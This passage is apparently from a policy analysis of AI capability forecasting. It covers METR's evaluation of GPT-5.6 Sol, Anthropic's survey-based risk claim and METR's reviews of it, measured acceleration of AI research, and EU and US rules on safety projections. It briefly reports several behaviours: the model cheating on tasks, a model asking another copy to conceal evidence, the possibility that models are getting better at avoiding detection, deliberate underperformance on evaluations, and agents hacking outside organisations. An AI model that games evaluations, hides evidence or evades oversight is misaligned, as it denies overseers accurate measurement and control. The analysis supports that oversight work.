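METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond anything METR's tasks can measure.

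METR reached the same conclusion about the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even when it scored the model's cheating as generously as possible. Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol the same way gave a result 24 times the usual one, which was too high to be a useful upper bound.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable evidence, since a very large jump would probably have shown up in other tests too. But in November 2025 METR had measured a new model to check whether the trend was holding. In June 2026 it used the trend in place of a reliable measurement, and it could not tell from the trend alone whether GPT-5.6 Sol had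 departed from it.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed incidents of misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have become better at avoiding detection, and that ordinary testing before release could not determine whether this was the case.

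### Longer tasks and real work

METR agrees with many of its critics that it has too few long tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. With the extra tasks, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The uncertainty is still large, and METR's staff have warned against taking its latest estimates too literally. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote in a comment quoted by Lee. METR also argues that the errors for different models are strongly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

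*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis from late 2026, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including from failed attempts that METR had ignored. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The projection's growth rate is therefore better supported than its starting point. However, the analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

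Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so growth rates from that period might overstate how fast later models would improve, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

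A more basic objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which is more like real work. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It also says that the times it gives for people to complete the tasks are typical of a new employee or a freelancer, and that someone who already knows the project would be faster. In its 2025 assessment, METR used the gap between tests and real work as a reason to worry less.

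The records from OpenAI support that use of the gap. With the same β as before, GPT-5.4's time horizon of 5.7 hours would imply success on about 63% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's estimate for two-to-four-hour research tasks in March was 23%. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that by late 2026 agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This may be partly because the companies' tasks belong to experts who know the work well, while METR times people who are new to it.

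METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed.

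AI systems can perform poorly on real work and still improve at it quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A forecast based on such records would need fewer assumptions about how test scores relate to research, but an outside evaluator would need the developer's data to make one.

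## A staff survey used to rule out automated AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its models could soon do AI research with little human help, much the same question METR had asked about OpenAI. It had fewer useful test results than METR, because most of the tests had become too easy for its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was "very low".

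Anthropic thinks automated research could have higher stakes than any other danger the document covers. If AI could do nearly all the research in a field such as robotics, cyberwarfare or AI, the first country or company to use it might gain lasting power over the rest. An AI system with dangerous goals could turn the new technology against people. AI that improves AI could also make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's staff had agreed that these outcomes were plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance such research, but had not agreed on how likely any of them was.

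### The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence about what the model could do:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark | solved about 21 of 45 |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | at or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | 0.613, where a rule-out needed less than 0.6 |
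| Survey of 16 technical staff | nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Tracking of progress from model to model | roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

The designer of the tests in the third row had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly above 0.6, so Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that the model was equivalent to one, and it relied on a survey of people who had used the model.

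The survey asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, whereas an earlier survey had concentrated on the heaviest users, who reported larger gains. The 16 respondents said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to weigh priorities against each other. Staff also praised its "raw power" but thought it lacked taste and could not revise its plans when it learned something new.

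Asking staff was sensible. They see the model fail at real work, which a test can't show once the model gets a perfect score, and they can answer within days. OpenAI had done the opposite with GPT-4o, trusting its metrics over its testers' impressions. The specific weaknesses staff described are also more useful than their vote, because anyone can later check whether a new model still has them.

### From 16 answers to a very low risk

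Anthropic's conclusion depends on four inferences:

1. The respondents did not expect the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so it will not be able to.
2. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't automate all of Anthropic's AI research.
3. A model that can't automate AI research can't automate research in any other dangerous field.
4. If a model can't fully automate research in any such field, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

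The second inference is the strongest. Anthropic's research includes the entry-level jobs, so a model that can't do those can't do all of it. There was also a gap between the two levels, since Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6 might be close to an entry-level researcher on well-defined tasks with clear measures of success, but still far from running the whole research programme.

The third treats AI research as an early proxy for all other research. Anthropic chose it because it is the field the company understands best, which is a good reason to study it but not a reason to think it will be automated first. A field where a computer can check designs automatically, so that a model can try thousands and keep the best, might be easier to automate than AI research, where experiments are expensive and the important questions are often vague.

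The fourth has the most serious gap, because Anthropic described a danger that comes from the speed of progress but argued only that full automation was far away. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction. This might make progress several times faster without full automation.

The first inference looks almost too simple to go wrong. Its problems come from how Anthropic asked the question and counted the answers.

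### What METR found in the survey

METR began an outside review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small team the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* appeared on 8 May.

The lowest answer that respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at one in a million would both have chosen it. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been unanimous and Anthropic would have read it as a rule-out. METR also thought 16 responses were too few, though it considered this a minor issue. The answer options matter more, because a larger sample would still not have shown how far below 50% respondents put the chance.

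Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered, but Anthropic counted the response as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". By METR's count, 15 people eventually put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

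The original answers look quite different from the published result. Five out of 16 is 31%, and with so few people, the share among all similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. Anthropic may well be right that the five misunderstood the question. But if it confused five people, it probably confused some of the other 11 too. Anthropic went back only to those whose answers implied more risk, so any mistaken answers that implied less risk went uncorrected. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and rated this too as a minor issue.

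The wording also favoured a rule-out. Anthropic had named the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter set of safeguards that a yes might trigger, and its opening lines described it as one of the main inputs to the decision about those safeguards. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could easily tell which answer the company expected.

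METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, since the developers in its 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI tools made them faster. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most a model could do with better tools when the people guessing had not used the model for long. Some respondents had used a non-final version of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR suggested changes to the survey that would take little effort. Anthropic could offer an answer such as "under 1%", or let respondents enter any percentage. It could survey more staff, use neutral wording, and report how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. METR also recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its spending on different research inputs.

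### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR rated the main claims in three ways. *Analytical rigor* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and conveys how strong the evidence is. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and included everything it could easily have shared. The possible results for these two ratings were sufficient, significant issues, or critical issues, meaning flaws bad enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion. The third rating, *agreement*, is whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, from Anthropic's evidence or elsewhere.

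| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | significant issues | not rated | uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| It would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | sufficient | not rated | agree |
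| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need to write more comprehensive reports | sufficient | not rated | agree |

METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. METR found these helpful but not sufficient.

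This is a fair way to judge the claim, but it makes the argument look stronger than it was. METR gave no critical ratings, although it would probably have given some if it had known only what Anthropic presented. The evidence that made the difference arrived after the release. By May, the three months in the survey question had also more or less passed, so METR could observe what Anthropic had needed to predict. An executive deciding in February could not draw on months of public use. The ratings for rigor therefore matter more than the rating for agreement when judging the quality of that decision.

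The review has two versions. In the original, METR found a significant issue with adequacy of information as well, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, while the published description omitted the word, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote the updated version, which the table comes from, on that assumption. METR recommends reading the original.

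Anthropic removed nothing from either version. It could have vetoed publication, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### Newer models and a new question

The review came with a warning that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given its staff an early version of that model on 24 February, the same month as the survey-based claim. By the time METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 became public, Anthropic's staff had been working with the considerably stronger model for ten weeks.

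Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy had meanwhile kept only the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. This threshold was closer to the danger the company had described, and it covered the case METR thought the February argument had missed, in which AI greatly speeds up research without taking it over.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reported that the model's gains were above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and judged, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model did not cross the threshold. In February, Anthropic could still point to roughly steady progress and did not have to explain gains above the trend.

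Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

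The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2, and a reader judging how soon Anthropic might need stronger safeguards would treat 1.2 and 1.97 very differently. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review when the August report came out but did not.

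Estimates kept rising in the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how fast its models were improving and why. They held about 15 interviews, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

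METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

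METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to expand its training compute faster. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

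METR's estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The index favours tasks that a computer can easily check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. All these estimates are above one, so there is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it doubled.

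None of this refutes the claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's finding depends heavily on unreleased models it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Opus 4.6 could have been unable to replace a junior researcher in February even if its successors transformed research by October. A smaller piece of the February evidence, Anthropic's low-confidence estimate that progress had been steady, does look doubtful in hindsight, because METR now dates the change of pace to about four months earlier. Anthropic could hardly have seen that at the time because it had so few new models to measure.

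The claim was about one model and those weaker than it, and its value to anyone deciding what to do next fell quickly. Each later statement covered a stronger model and gave less reassurance:

| Published in 2026 | Models covered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker | far from automating research, risk very low |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | doubling not reached, less confidence than ever before |
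| August | models up to 15 July | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November | models up to October | progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI |

METR took two months to review the first of these statements. A review that long is useful for learning how a company reasons, but it comes too late to affect decisions about the company's best model if a better one replaces it within weeks.

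### Staff estimates of their own productivity

The February survey also asked staff how much more productive the model made them. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model reported about a 12-fold speedup in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

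METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the company's speedup should be much smaller. Cotra was at METR by then but took no part in the assessment, had not seen the full version, and was writing in a personal capacity.

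A model's overall ability grows through more training compute and through better software, such as improved algorithms. AI assistants speed up only the software part. Software research in turn needs both people's work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, making people *s* times faster speeds up the research by only √*s*. Anthropic's rough estimates for 2018 to 2024, the ones used earlier to show how a safety buffer runs out, attribute about 40% of growth to training compute and 60% to better software. Putting these together gives

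overall acceleration = 0.4 + 0.6 × √*s*

| Speedup of staff | Source | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | lowest answer in February | 1.1 |
| 2 | median in February | 1.2 |
| 8 | highest answer in February | 2.1 |
| 6 | staff using Claude Mythos 5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | staff using the best internal model in October | 2.5 |

By this calculation, a doubling requires staff to work about seven times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which she raises to roughly ten because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner when they work faster. She finds it striking that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, since her estimate could be substantially higher or lower and the staff figure is the kind of answer that METR distrusts.

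The table also shows a range that the February argument left out. Taken at face value, the productivity answers from those 16 people were compatible with anything from an 8% acceleration to a doubling. Anthropic used the survey to rule out full automation, but it could not establish whether research was already speeding up a great deal.

Outsiders have disputed such figures before. When Anthropic appeared to claim that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive, a contributor to the online discussion *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* guessed, with low confidence, that they were really working about 1.55 times as fast. Under the formula, a fourfold gain gives an overall acceleration of 1.6, while a gain of 1.55 times gives about 1.15. Another contributor pointed out that employees of AI companies have long described their next model as transformative.

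Self-reports can still be useful for comparison over time if a company asks the same kind of people the same question and their errors stay about the same. Anthropic's self-reports don't quite meet that condition, because in February it deliberately looked beyond its most enthusiastic users, while the October figure comes from people who were using its strongest model. Some of the rise from 2 to 12 may be due to the difference in who answered.

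### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and say which findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

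According to Mowshowitz, the team's data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, how much code staff produced, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic declined a few requests and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews.

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark index and dispute the 1.9, but they can't assess the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. They also can't check METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to hold back further progress over the next 12 months. METR itself was not confident of this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

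METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. METR's own staff disagreed to some extent, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An outsider would learn a lot from seeing what experts with access to all the evidence disagreed about.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for moving faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. If the evidence shows which techniques make AI research twice as fast, publishing it might well do more harm than good.

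But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A government body or a second group of reviewers could read the full version under the same confidentiality as METR and report whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Until somebody else reads it, the public depends on METR's judgement, which is still much better than depending on Anthropic's alone.

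Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review completely, but it removed nothing, and readers could follow every objection to the survey. In the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, and readers saw far less of the evidence it relied on. Anthropic probably removed nothing in the spring because 16 questionnaire answers are of no use to a competitor. As reviewers get access to better evidence, they will probably be able to publish less of it.

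### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress. METR's formal position was only that the July models had plausibly crossed it, and it estimated that the pace in October was about double.

The measured value of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below two. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest that the company sustained without much help from AI, while METR's figure uses the average pace before October 2025. If the fastest earlier period had been 20% quicker than that average, 1.9 would become about 1.6. A company could use these numbers to argue that the value is above two or below it, which is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive.

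McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to the policy and how it would strengthen safety and security.

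That week, as Cotra noted, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* goes further, saying that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. On either account, Anthropic and Cotra disagree mainly about whether the company has already seen progress double or only expects it to.

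## What European and American rules require of safety projections

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They may redact only what national security laws require. Anthropic therefore has much less freedom to withhold information from the EU than it had with METR's autumn assessment, from which it had the right to remove anything that was not already public.

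The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and developers that don't sign it must comply by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code about severe risks, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has it. Every developer of such a model must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

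### Forecasts, assumptions and margins

A developer that signs the chapter writes a safety framework, much like the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must give reasons for it, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". This requirement is close to what Barnett and Thiergart asked for, but it covers only the timing.

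The Code also requires the developer to review, at least once a year, whether its framework suits the way it expects to build and use models over the next 12 months. In its report on a model, the developer must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. The Code's preamble endorses "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" as a way to identify risks before the data are complete.

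The report must explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and give the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. The second requirement comes close to requiring a list of critical assumptions, but a developer could probably meet it by naming a condition as vague as "a major advance in capabilities", unless the AI Office objected.

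When the developer compares a model with its tiers, it has to add a safety margin. The margin must take account of three things that could go wrong:

- The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be mistaken. The Code's examples are poor elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or turns them off.

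The Code gives no number for any of these. The reference to historical accuracy could still matter a great deal, because a company can use its past accuracy only if it has recorded its earlier forecasts and checked them. OpenAI, for instance, did not compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, with a large enough sample and no test questions in the training data. External validity means that the result can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions and how varied the test environment is. Because it is easier to document a difference than to show that it doesn't matter, a developer could satisfy this requirement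 and still be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

Evaluators must put at least as much effort into eliciting the model's capabilities as likely attackers would, and give the model the tools its customers will have. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

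### One release, step by step

A hypothetical developer is about to release a model and is worried about cyberattacks. Under its framework, a model reaches a certain tier when it can break into half of 200 simulated company networks. In January the developer forecast that it would have such a model between October and the following June, assuming its models kept improving at their recent pace. In September it tests the new model, which breaks into 60 of the 200 networks, or 30%. Allowing for chance, the true rate on networks of this kind is probably between 24% and 37%.

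The developer now needs a margin. After its last five assessments, outside testers got more out of its models than its own staff had, typically by a factor of 1.2 and at worst by 1.4. It also expects new tools to improve the model by a factor of 1.2 before its next report, in six months. Using the typical error gives

30% × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 43%

and using the worst error gives

30% × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 50.4%

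If it starts from 37%, the top of the range, even the typical error gives 53%. The first calculation puts the model below the tier, and the other two put it above. All three are defensible, and the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the result depends on the choice of margin.

The developer also has a classifier that blocked 98% of harmful requests in tests. If each harmful request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success, so the developer can't treat the classifier as removing 98% of the danger.

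Next, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate need not be numerical, since the Code allows ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". If the developer chooses those ratings, relies on the first calculation and judges the risk acceptable, it may release the model. If it judges the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become unacceptable soon, it must strengthen its safeguards or restrict the release, and then assess the risk again.

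The developer should give the AI Office the report by the day of release. The report contains the justification, the details of the margin, the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how the developer made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim version with the reasons for release.

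The developer has extrapolated at seven points, and the Code asks for a different kind of support at each:

| Point in the process | What the developer assumes | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next tier | progress will continue at its recent pace | reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
| Test score | the simulated networks resemble real ones | evidence of external validity |
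| Elicitation | attackers will not get much more out of the model | effort that matches the attackers' |
| Risk estimate | the score indicates how much harm could follow | scenarios and "state-of-the-art" methods |
| Safety margin | past errors and gains are a guide to future ones | a description and justification of the margin |
| Safeguards | attackers will not find a reliable way round them | tests under attack, and the chance that the safeguards weaken |
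| Use after release | customers will use the model as expected | stated assumptions, then monitoring |

The risk estimate is the weakest of these because there is no agreed way to infer real-world risk from a test result. Even a "state-of-the-art" method may be little more than expert opinion.

After release, the developer must update the report if a condition stated in it is met, if the model or its use changes materially, or if a serious incident undermines the original argument. Even if none of these happens, the developer must generally update the reports for its most capable models every six months. In the example, the update would show whether the factors of 1.2 were large enough.

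### When one model's results count for another

Many releases are small variations on an existing model, and testing each one fully would be wasteful. The Code therefore lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. There are three conditions:

- The developer can foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
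- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reports.

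This is the Frontier Model Forum's least resource-intensive method, but here it has legal consequences. It is much stricter than the fourfold testing interval in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, because the Code allows almost no gain.

It still assumes that two models with the same benchmark scores are about equally dangerous, which is doubtful for behaviour, as the study of models trained to sound warm showed. The third condition covers a difference in behaviour only if the developer knows about it, and OpenAI did not know how much its April 2025 update flattered people. (Flattery isn't one of the Code's four compulsory risks either, though the Code lists public mental health among the subjects a developer must consider when it looks for others.)

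A further problem is that the reference model may never have been assessed under the Code. It must either have gone through the Code's full process or have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 meets the second condition, despite Anthropic's doubts about its biological weapons risk. An older model is disqualified if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

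Small increases could also add up, because nothing in the text appears to stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one once it has completed the required process. If each of ten models scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth would score 22% higher than the original reference. An auditor could catch this by comparing each new model with the original reference as well as the latest one.

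If a reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than it looked, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the testing it skipped. The Code does not automatically require the developer to withdraw the dependent models in the meantime, though other duties may require it to act sooner.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list.

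The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information or access to a model, ordering a developer to reduce a risk, having a model withdrawn, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But it describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

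The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set, sent to companies the Commission has not named, concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

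By October the Commission was looking into AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Under the Code, developers should manage risks throughout development, but the full report is due only when a model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the AI Office received any argument that it was safe. METR's projection for OpenAI concerned this period of internal use before release.

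In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Requesting information is so far the only formal power the AI Office is known to have used against developers of advanced models.

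Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces rules that took effect on 10 August and cover the Commission's own tests of a model. The Commission may demand the same access as the developer's staff, including the model's weights and source code. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office could use these powers to repeat a developer's tests and check its assumptions directly, whereas METR could not check most of OpenAI's assurances for itself.

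### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026. All three require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California and Illinois impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

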